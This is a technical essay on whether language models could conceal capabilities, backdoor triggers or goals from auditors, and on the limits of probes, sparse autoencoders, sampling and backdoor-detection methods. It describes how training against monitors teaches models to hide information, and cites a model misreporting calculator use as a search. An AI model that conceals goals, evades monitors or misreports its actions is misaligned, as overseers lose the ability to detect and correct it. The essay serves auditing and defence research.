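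Multi-step decoding also gives auditors another chance to find a feature. If the model decodes the feature and then uses it in an ordinary layer, the decoded feature should be linearly readable just before that layer. Auditors who probe only one layer could miss it, so a negative result from linear probes is stronger evidence if the probes cover all layers.

### Computing new features from stored ones

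A capability requires a model to combine features into new ones as well as recover them. The simplest case is a logical AND, such as "this text is French and contains a recipe". A hidden behaviour could depend on a similar combination of two ordinary features. One neuron can compute the AND of two features that are each 0 or 1 by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU. With one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair among a million features would take about 500 billion neurons.

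In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) instead use each neuron for many pairs of features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it activates only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both features. Other active features cause some false readings, but these are small on average if few features are active. When the input features are themselves in superposition, one theorem shows that a width of order √m, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to compute all pairwise ANDs of m features.

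Those logarithmic factors are huge at realistic sizes. In the easier case, where each input feature has its own entry, Shi and colleagues calculate a factor of about 25 billion for a million features. We can learn from the theorem how the width grows in principle, but not what a real layer can do.

Hänni and colleagues also show that even a layer with random weights makes pairwise ANDs readable with the right readout vectors. A successful probe for a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. A feature is linearly separable if a threshold on some linear reading always distinguishes active from inactive. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable while no single layer can make their AND separable, which can happen when the gap between the active and inactive readings is extremely small. An auditor may therefore be able to read features that the model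 can't easily combine.

Li and colleagues ask how many dimensions an activation needs if a separate readout unit computes the AND of each pair of features. Their formulas, which are exact only for very large systems, give about 9,300 dimensions for a million features with 50 active, only moderately more than the 7,000 from Vompa's bound for reading the features themselves. With 9,300 dimensions and well-chosen thresholds, all 500 billion ANDs would probably be correct on a random input. Errors tend to cluster because an unusual reading of one feature affects every pair that includes it.

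An activation can contain enough information for an enormous number of combinations, but the model still needs neurons and weights to select the ones it uses. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses this to derive a limit on what a model can compute. Specifying one pair among a million features takes about 39 bits, so a list of a million ANDs of such pairs takes about 39 million bits. If an architecture can compute any such list just by changing its weights, the weights must be able to hold at least that much information.

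In general, computing m′ chosen ANDs requires a number of bits proportional to m′·log m′, even if the network makes some errors. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about n²/log n chosen features, up to a constant. For n = 4,096, n²/log n is about 1.4 million. The same space can hold far more directions than that at an overlap of 0.1, so the number of available directions hardly limits what a layer can compute.

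Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach their limit, using about √m′·log m′ neurons. Their basic version allows only two active inputs, and extending it to k inputs adds a factor of 2ᵏ to the size of the network, which is about 10¹⁵ for k = 50. Hänni and colleagues construct a network of width d that imitates a logical circuit about d^1.5 features wide through many layers. The required width also grows with k², so with 50 active features and a width of 4,096, the formula without its logarithmic factors allows a circuit only two features wide.

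Hänni and colleagues compute all pairs with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's lower bound seems to allow. Shi and colleagues explain that the tasks differ. Computing every pair is one fixed task with a short description, whereas Adler and Shavit's bound is for an architecture that can compute any chosen list of pairs, in any order. A particular hidden function may also need far fewer neurons than their bound suggests.

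A network can compute exactly even though its readings always contain interference. Borobia and colleagues distinguish recovering a feature's exact strength from deciding whether it is on or off. No linear readout can recover the exact strengths of all features when they outnumber the dimensions. But an on-or-off decision only requires the reading to fall on the correct side of a threshold, and this can succeed for every feature. Both constructions use such decisions to clean up the signal before errors accumulate over many layers. Shi and colleagues caution that this distinction doesn't explain the different widths in the theorems, since a sufficiently accurate approximate reading becomes exact once a threshold is applied.

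It is less clear whether training finds these arrangements. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a network with 50 neurons that had to apply the ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. In an early version, the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later researchers traced this advantage to an unintended linear term in the task. Without that term, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. When researchers used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all 100. The experiments show that training can find shared computation, but language models aren't trained on either of these losses, so we can't tell from these results how much of it they use.

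### The limit set by the number of weights

If hidden knowledge and computations have to fit in the weights, the weights' capacity limits how much a model can hide. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on strings of random tokens. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits it takes to write down the data with and without the trained model's help, and counted the difference as memorised. The amount memorised rose with dataset size, then levelled off at the model's capacity.

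The models' average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the precision of the weights raised capacity by less than a tenth, so most of the extra bits didn't store anything the models could recall.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. One megabyte of hidden knowledge, roughly the plain text of a long novel, is 8 million bits and would take up about 2.2 million parameters, or 0.03% of the model. These estimates are extrapolations, because the largest model in the table of capacity measurements has only 6.9 million parameters.

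Other measurements give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, which would raise the megabyte's share to 0.05%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on random data, which would raise it to about 0.13%. Capacity per parameter depends on the model and its training, but the share is tiny in every case.

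A hidden capability may need much less than a megabyte if it reuses skills the model already has. A switch that turns an existing behaviour on or off could consist of one vector that writes a feature and another that reads it. At a width of 4,096, the two vectors contain 8,192 numbers, about a millionth of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model would also need to detect when to use the switch, but an AND of two existing features could be enough. The capacity limit rules out a hidden ten-gigabyte library in such a model, but not a hidden manual or a switch.

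## Does training have a reason to use directions that nobody reads?

A hidden manual or switch would fit in a large model, but something in training would still have to put it there. In ordinary training, gradient descent reduces a loss that measures the model's error in predicting the next token of a text, and this loss has no term for what an auditor can see. If we rotated every activation of a trained model and adjusted the weights to match, the outputs and the loss would stay the same, but an auditor's fixed set of directions would pick up different features. The loss therefore gives training no reason to favor directions that the auditor doesn't probe. Some details of real architectures and optimizers depend on the individual entries of the activation, but not on any auditor.

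Training even has a reason to use directions that are fairly easy to find. Many parts of a model may write the feature "this text is French", for example in response to French words, a request for a translation or a Paris dateline. Many others may read it to choose vocabulary, accents or punctuation. If ten writers each used a separate direction, twenty readers would need 200 connections to read them all. With one shared direction, the writers and readers need 30 connections in total, and any new writer reaches all twenty readers. Gradient descent can find such a direction without planning. Each training text slightly changes the direction that a few of the writers and readers use. Changes that agree across many texts add up, and the rest tend to cancel.

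This argument doesn't apply to a concept that passes between only two circuits. If one circuit writes the concept and one reads it, any direction works as long as both use it, and no other circuit gives training a reason to prefer a common direction. The switch described earlier is such a concept. A goal that shapes behaviour in many situations would need many circuits to read it, so the argument is more reassuring about broad goals than about narrow switches. A direction that only two circuits use isn't necessarily hidden, though, because a sparse autoencoder can learn it from texts in which the feature is active.

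### Which features training keeps, crowds or drops

In toy models, a feature's frequency strongly affects whether it gets a direction. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress 1,000 features of unequal frequency into 10 to 100 dimensions. They varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With strong decay, the networks kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and ignored the rest. With weak decay, or with a term that pushed the vectors toward length one, they kept nearly all the features in overlapping directions. One network can therefore lack a rare feature that another network of the same width has learned from the same data.

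Open language models look more like the networks that kept nearly every feature. In four model families, Liu and colleagues found that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, as their theory predicts when a model represents all features and they overlap. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the output layer, so it doesn't explain how loss depends on width in the rest of the network.

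*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) works out when a toy network keeps every feature. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, however wide the layer is, while keeping it adds interference that shrinks as the layer gets wider. For n features with E active on average, the two effects balance at a width proportional to E·ln(n/E). For a million features with 50 active, this is about 500 dimensions, up to a constant factor, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions should have room for them all.

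Unequal frequencies raise this threshold. As the width grows, the networks add features in order from most to least frequent. Frequent features also take up more of the space and are subject to less interference. The theory covers only moderate differences in frequency, but the most common words in a language are vastly more frequent than the rarest.

Importance, meaning how much an error on a feature adds to the loss, has a similar effect. In a simplified model that Shi and colleagues review, each feature gets a whole dimension, a fraction of one, or nothing. The three spokes in a plane, for instance, get two thirds of a dimension each. A feature of intermediate importance gets a fraction only if it is sparse enough, and otherwise gets a whole dimension or nothing. If the feature is usually 0 and otherwise 1 or −1, it is sparse enough when it is active on fewer than a third of inputs.

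Measurements on larger models fit this picture. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for neurons that behave alike in independently trained language models. The researchers ran pairs of models on about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. As the models grew from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches rose as the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the number of neurons, so a fiftyfold increase in neurons gives only 7 to 15 times as many matches. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

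Dravid and colleagues explain this by assuming that the most important features have largely dedicated neurons, which recur across models. They assume that less important features share neurons in patterns that differ between models, and that the number of these features grows faster with model size. If this is right, these features make up a larger share of the total in larger models, and an auditor can't transfer a neuron-level map of them to a new model.

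Networks don't add features just because they have room for them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of features a network uses from how evenly its activity is spread over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The estimate is 100 if 100 latents have equal shares, and much lower if a few dominate. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the estimate didn't exceed the number of neurons. Training image classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading inputs raised the estimate if the task was easy for the network's size and lowered it if the task was hard. However, the method counts only features that the autoencoder has learned, so it can't rule out others.

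Chance also affects where features end up. Shi and colleagues describe how random starting weights can put several features on one neuron, even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Regularisation or noise during training can then keep them there. An auditor who reads one neuron at a time could misinterpret these features, although nothing in training rewarded concealment.

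Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to keep the features of a capability that helps only on rare inputs. If the model keeps them anyway, their directions probably overlap with those of other features, which makes them harder for an auditor to distinguish from interference.

### Activity that the output layer barely reads

Ordinary training also leaves information where particular tools can't detect it. The best-studied example involves the output layer, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that adding a vector δ to the activation changes the scores by Wδ. If δ lies in a direction that W maps close to zero, even a large δ barely changes the predictions, and benchmarks or other tests of the output won't detect it. The logit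 lens misses the same directions because it applies W to the activations of earlier layers to see which tokens they favor.

Researchers can find these directions with a singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions by how strongly W responds to them. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the weakest 5%, which it called "dark", in Meta's Llama 2 models and found that they mainly support attention sinks. Cancedda had suspected instead that models use them to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

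Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, must distribute a fixed total of attention. A head with nothing useful to copy puts most of its attention on the first token. An early layer marks that token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark directions, where it has little effect on the output. When Cancedda swapped the dark parts of activations between texts at every token except the first, the prediction error hardly changed.

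Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found another use for directions that the output layer ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen of these directions among its 768 dimensions, and some neurons in its final layer write almost only to them. These neurons act through the normalisation step before the output layer, which rescales the activation to a standard size. The formula Wδ leaves this step out. When a neuron adds length in an ignored direction, the step shrinks the rest of the activation. The scores move closer together, so the model spreads its probability over more tokens, but its top choice usually stays the same. Multiplying each neuron's output by W, a standard way to measure its effect, would have missed this mechanism.

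Later work revised Cancedda's conclusion about the dark directions. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the weakest 5% of directions (205 of 4,096) in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models passages containing a false fact and checked whether the models rated the passage's answer as more likely than an alternative. Qwen did so in 88% of cases on one dataset. When the researchers shuffled the dark parts of the activations in layers 20 to 23 among all tokens except the first, the figure fell to 22%. Shuffling other directions, chosen to damage ordinary text prediction by the same amount, lowered it only to 81%.

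The results were reversed when Qwen had to recall facts without a passage: the dark shuffle lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points, and the comparison shuffle lowered it by 14 to 17. Exchanging dark parts between texts also nearly eliminated Qwen's ability to copy a repeated string of random tokens. The effects were smaller in Llama, where preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%. Even so, directions that the output layer barely reads help both models use the text they are given. This hardly affects the average prediction error on ordinary text, which may be why Cancedda's exchange test did not detect it.

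*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports a broader version of the same pattern in nine small models of GPT-2's size. Most of their computation happens roughly at right angles to the output layer's directions, and only the last few layers turn the result toward them. If these models resemble the released GPT-2 Small, only about a dozen directions are almost invisible to the output layer, which means much of this content is probably still faintly visible to it.

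The layers in between also read some parts of the activation only weakly. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found 5 to 10 massive activations in each of four models with 135 million to 2.6 billion parameters. These are entries of the residual stream whose values exceed the others by orders of magnitude. Later layers keep adding to these entries but read them weakly. For one of the main reading matrices, the squared weights for a typical massive entry were 28% to 43% of the average in the layer that read it least.

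This weak reading appeared earlier in training than the mechanism that amplifies the entries. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues forced one reading pathway to stay open, other pathways compensated and the massive activations persisted. So training can maintain a gap between what layers write and what they read, for reasons unrelated to audits. The gap doesn't hide anything in this case, because massive activations are the easiest numbers to notice in the residual stream.

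An auditor could find all of this activity by examining the activations directly. Auditors miss the dark directions only if they rely on the output or on W. Newer tools that translate activations into words also miss part of the activity.

### When the audit becomes part of training

Training has no reason to conceal information under the ordinary loss, but it gains one if a monitor's readings become part of the training signal. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that models can then learn to move information to where the monitor doesn't detect it. Someone who deliberately plants a hidden behaviour can also give training a reason for concealment.

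Many safety researchers conclude that developers should keep audit tools out of training, just as they keep test questions out of the training data. Breaking this rule is known as "The Most Forbidden Technique". The rule also has to cover indirect influence, such as selecting models by whether they pass the audit.

Keeping tools that read a model's internals out of training has drawbacks. A developer may want a model to behave well for the right reasons, and not only because it has detected a test, and that goal may be easier to specify from the model's internals than from its behaviour. Developers already train on behaviour and then test it, although this creates a similar problem. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether training makes readings of internals unreliable more easily than it does tests of behaviour, and a ban would prevent those experiments. The ban also protects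 less if the tools aren't yet reliable enough to serve as a final test.

Goodfire develops interpretability tools for use in training, so it has a commercial interest in this question. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company accepts that simple ways of training against a probe make the probe unreliable, but it describes an experiment in which a probe kept working. Goodfire used the probe to reward a model for making up fewer facts, and ran it on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights didn't change during training. The method reduced the made-up facts and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect such errors in the trained model. This is evidence that a probe can remain useful through some kinds of training, but the same method might not work on a concealed goal, which is a different target from made-up facts.

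Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This protects the audit only if training against the first set doesn't weaken the second. Two probes that read the same activations may rely on the same directions, so a change that defeats one could defeat both. Before relying on a test that finds nothing, an auditor therefore needs to know which tools influenced training and how closely the testing tools resemble them.

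## Can an auditor cover every direction, or every input?

An auditor could try to keep features from lying in unread directions by reading so many directions that none is left. This is easy if measured by the share of an activation's squared length that the readings capture. Suppose the auditor measures an activation with 4,096 entries along 1,000 directions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The readings determine only the part of the activation that lies in the 1,000-dimensional space these directions span. A random unit vector's squared length is, on average, spread equally over 4,096 perpendicular axes, so the readings capture an average of 1,000/4,096 of it, or 24%. With 4,096 such directions, the readings capture all of it, and the auditor could rebuild the activation exactly.

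A sparse autoencoder's dictionary with tens of thousands of latents normally spans the whole space too, so no direction lies strictly outside it. This guarantees very little, because an auditor who records the activation's 4,096 entries as independent readings already has the complete information but still has to find a particular feature's readout vector to read that feature.

### A probe near every direction

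An auditor who looks at each reading separately can detect a feature only if it clearly changes at least one of them. With 4,096 perpendicular probes, the squares of a feature's overlaps add up to 1, so the largest square is at least 1/4,096 and the largest overlap is at least 1/64, or 0.016. A feature spread evenly over all the probes has this minimum overlap. In the earlier example with 50 active features, interference typically changed a reading by 0.11, about seven times as much. A feature in a randomly chosen direction has a largest overlap of about 0.06, which is still well below the typical interference.

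Suppose the auditor instead wants a probe within 60 degrees of every possible direction, so that some probe always reads at least half of a feature's strength. We can bound the number of probes by the share of the sphere each one covers. In a ball of radius 1, the points within 60 degrees of a probe, as seen from the center, form a cone with a rounded end. This cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius sin 60°, or 0.866, centered halfway to the surface in the probe's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, volume grows as the 4,096th power of the radius, so the cone fills at most 0.866⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the large ball, or about 10⁻²⁵⁶. The rounded end covers the same share of the sphere's surface. Large negative readings would also reveal a feature, so each probe covers an equal area on the opposite side, and the auditor needs at least 4 × 10²⁵⁵ probes.

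Lowering the target overlap to 0.1 doesn't help much, because reaching it for every direction still takes at least 7 billion probes, and a reading that small is no larger than typical interference. The auditor has too many directions to try because of the same geometry that gives a model room for so many nearly separate ones.

### Finding the direction from examples

An auditor who has activations in which the feature is active doesn't have to search blindly. Suppose the rest of each activation is random noise with a standard deviation of one unit along every direction, which gives the noise a total length of about √4,096 = 64 units. Suppose also that the feature, when active, adds 10 units along its own direction. After the auditor subtracts the average ordinary activation, one example contains 10 units of the feature and about 64 units of noise. Its cosine with the feature's direction is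 10/√(10² + 64²), or 0.15, about ten times the overlap that 4,096 perpendicular probes guarantee.

Averaging N examples keeps the feature's component at 10 units and shrinks the noise to 64/√N. With 14 examples, the average has a cosine of 0.5 with the feature's direction, an angle of about 60 degrees. With 100 examples, the cosine rises to 0.84. The auditor can therefore estimate the direction from the activations instead of guessing it.

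This works only if the feature is the only consistent difference between the examples and ordinary text. If an auditor compares French recipes with English news, the difference between the averages mixes the French feature with the recipe feature. More importantly, the auditor needs to know which inputs activate the feature, and for a hidden capability, perhaps nobody knows that.

### Finding the direction without labels

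Without labels, the auditor can look for directions along which the activations have unusually high variance. A feature that is only sometimes active adds variance along its own direction. If it has strength s and is active on a small fraction f of samples, it adds about f·s². The auditor computes the covariance matrix of the activations, which gives the variance along any direction, and finds the directions with the most variance.

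The spiked covariance model describes when this works. It assumes that the noise has the same variance σ² along every direction, and that a few directions have some extra variance. With d dimensions and n samples, and both large, the extra variance stands out only if it exceeds

σ²√(d/n)

*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits this threshold to Jinho Baik and Jack Silverstein. It credits Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché with discovering the transition earlier, for complex-valued data. For 4,096 dimensions and a million samples, the threshold is √(4,096/1,000,000), or 0.064, times the noise variance.

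A threshold exists because sampling errors make some directions look more variable than others even when no feature is present. If the true variance is 1 everywhere, the largest measured variance is about (1 + 0.064)², or 1.132. Sampling errors also inflate the measured variance of a real feature's direction. According to *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model* (2018), a true variance ℓ above the threshold appears as ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), where γ is d/n. At ℓ = 1.064 this equals 1.132, the same as the largest variance that noise produces alone. Below the threshold, the direction with the largest measured variance doesn't help locate the feature, because its squared overlap with the feature's direction tends to zero, according to *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016).

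Suppose the feature with a strength of 10 units is active once in 1,000 samples. It adds 0.1 to the variance and appears at 1.145, slightly above the noise. The auditor's best guess at its direction has a cosine of about 0.75 with the true direction. If the feature is active only once in 10,000 samples, it adds 0.01 and the auditor misses it. The million samples still contain about 100 activations with this feature, and averaging just those would give a cosine of 0.84, but the auditor can't tell which ones they are.

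More data lowers the threshold, to 0.01 with about 41 million samples, and any fixed amount of extra variance eventually becomes detectable. The auditor can also use more than the variance. Along the correct direction, a hundred readings near 10 would be conspicuous, since a million draws of bell-shaped noise rarely include a value above 5. Sparse autoencoders look for directions with this pattern of rare, strong activity, although rarity causes problems for them too.

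Real activations don't have equal noise along every direction. Massive activations and thousands of harmless features add variance of their own. The auditor can rescale the activations to even out the variance, but should compute the rescaling from other data, because computing it from the audited sample would remove the difference the auditor is looking for. Even then, a direction that clears the threshold is only a candidate, and the auditor has to work out what it represents.

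### What a clean sample of inputs rules out

All these searches fail if the feature is inactive in every recorded activation. An auditor can't realistically test every input or every direction. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token sequences, and a hidden behaviour could depend on any of them. The auditor can instead sample inputs and use statistics to estimate an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

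If a behaviour has probability p on each independent sample, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees none in n samples can be 95% confident that the behaviour's frequency is below 3/n. After ten million such samples, the limit is 3 in ten million, or about 300 occurrences in a billion uses. The same rule limits how often a feature activates, provided a probe would recognise it when active.

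The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every occurrence. If a detector catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 600 in a billion. The rule also assumes that the samples resemble real use, which is hard to arrange before a model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one approach, in which researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply, and have the new model write another. This also makes the new model less likely to behave well because it has noticed a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations; the figure was 5.4% for real traffic and almost 100% for traditional test sets.

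The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a run of a million would probably miss. The chance of catching even one case would be about 10%. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports a preregistered hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate takes 100,000 samples without such behaviour.

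Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts for known behaviours after the release of GPT-5.4. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. More samples would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty without correcting for those differences.

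The auditor can also choose unusual inputs, and testingthewaters suggests gibberish, malicious prompts, tokens known to provoke strange outputs, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Such a search may find a behaviour that ordinary sampling would miss, but the 3/n rule then doesn't bound how often that behaviour occurs in real use, because the inputs are not a random sample of that use.

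### Estimating what sampling can't reach

Researchers have developed methods for estimating probabilities well below 1/n. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) call this low-probability estimation. They estimated how often a small transformer would rank a particular token first on a given distribution of inputs. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. An ordinary sample of that size has less than one chance in 10,000 of containing an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

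One group of methods uses importance sampling, in which the auditor draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the event more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution produces some input 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence of that input gets a weight of 1/1,000. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation from the end of the network into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token even though none of the originals did.

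Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found characteristic errors in both approaches. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. Decomposition, which assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent, overestimated the probability of the rarest events. Their method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance are enough to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. At each step, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, varies them, and selects again.

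This method had less bias, but it depends on a distribution fitted to the activations, and it badly underestimated the probability of some tokens when the fit was wrong at the extremes. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might prefer the method that overestimates, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure. These results come from transformers with at most four layers, and the event was always a single token.

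For larger models, researchers have studied more natural behaviours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each query in a test set produces an unwanted output, even if no sampled answer contains it, and extrapolates from the ten highest values to larger numbers of queries. In the formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴ for the worst of 100,000.

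Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test whether such forecasts hold when the kind of query changes, and they note that a small test set may miss the most extreme cases.

A model may also show a behaviour in only a few of its many possible answers to the same question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always gave its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one. To use fewer samples, they added a vector to the activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the sampled answers to correct for the change.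 They could then estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from about 500 samples. To do the same for a concealed capability, an auditor would first need a way to make the model show it more often.

Some methods need only a model's outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. They generate prompts by passing random numbers through another model's token embeddings, and their estimates depend considerably on which model they use for this. They note that these probabilities can be used to compare models but don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

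All these methods require the auditor to specify which outputs count as the behaviour. Most also rely on some inputs, answers or activations that come partway to producing it. A password may provide none. If getting nine of its ten tokens right has no effect, the splitting method has no partial successes to select, and the worst queries show no trend to extrapolate. A small estimate is then weak evidence that no trigger exists.

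ARC hopes to avoid this problem by calculating probabilities from the weights without running the model on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate distribution of activations through the network layer by layer. Using about as much computation as running the network on N random inputs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. So far it works only for simple networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the method's approximations don't track, and a hidden capability would be part of that structure.

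### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. A monitor that runs while the model is in use only has to detect the trigger when it appears in an input, not find it beforehand. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game between an attacker and a defender.

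The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker makes an altered version of f that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it is. The defender can inspect the function completely but never sees the other version.

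A defender with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoor trigger by learning a replacement function. The defender uses the received function to label a limited number of random inputs, learns a new function from these labels, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. If the attacker changed at most a fraction ε of all inputs, a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including a changed one, so the new function usually shows no trace of the backdoor. The defender repeats the process with fresh inputs and reports a trigger if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

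The defender's chance of success depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can succeed almost every time only if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender therefore does better when a change affects very few inputs, because such a change is inconsistent with the rest of the function's behavior.

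For large models, this guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. A network's VC dimension is generally at least comparable to its number of weights, so with 8 billion weights, ε would have to be far below one in 8 billion. Ten million clean samples rule out only behaviours more common than 3 in ten million. Neither argument covers triggers between these two frequencies, although the theorem describes the worst case and a real trigger might be easier to detect.

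The voting strategy also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can detect every backdoor in general circuits, even with full access to the circuits' description.

For simple functions, the defender can do better by examining how the function computes its answer. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no entry of the input after another until it reaches an endpoint, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion (one in 2³⁰) reaches any given endpoint that is 30 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million therefore goes that deep. To change the answer on very few inputs, including the trigger, the attacker generally has to send the trigger down an unusually long path. The defender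 can count the checks and report a trigger if there are too many, which takes no more time than running the tree once.

An auditor might hope to do the same with a neural network by watching for components in unusual states. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample that Thomas Read found using logical formulas. An original formula and an altered one give different answers on only one input out of 2ⁿ, the trigger. In the altered formula, every component receives each of its possible combinations of inputs at least an eighth of the time on random data. Each component therefore looks ordinary on the trigger, and only the way the components work together reveals it. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that is almost never active, so what an auditor can see depends on how the formula is written.

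The game is an imperfect model of a hidden goal that arises in training. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make detection impossible. In a real model, the conditions for the hidden behaviour would come from the architecture and the training data, and would not necessarily be random. Christiano and colleagues also doubt defences that learn a replacement function, since a similar learning process may have produced the hidden behaviour. But a developer, unlike the defender in the game, can examine the training data and the whole course of training, which may be enough to detect a trigger that the finished model's weights obscure.

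## What do sparse autoencoders leave out?

Auditors who can't try every direction usually rely on a sparse autoencoder to choose which ones to try. What the autoencoder misses shows up most directly in its reconstruction error, the part of each activation that it fails to rebuild. Part of this error is predictable, so auditors can't dismiss it all as random noise. This predictability suggests that the error contains features missing from the autoencoder's dictionary.

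### The parts of the reconstruction error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied published SAEs for three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and recorded each SAE's error vectors. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 of these activations to predict the error vector from the original activation, then tested it on the rest.

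A feature without a latent, like the recipe feature in the three-spoke example, should produce predictable error, because a linear readout of the activation can estimate the feature's strength. The error from a latent narrowly crossing or missing its threshold is not a linear function of the activation.

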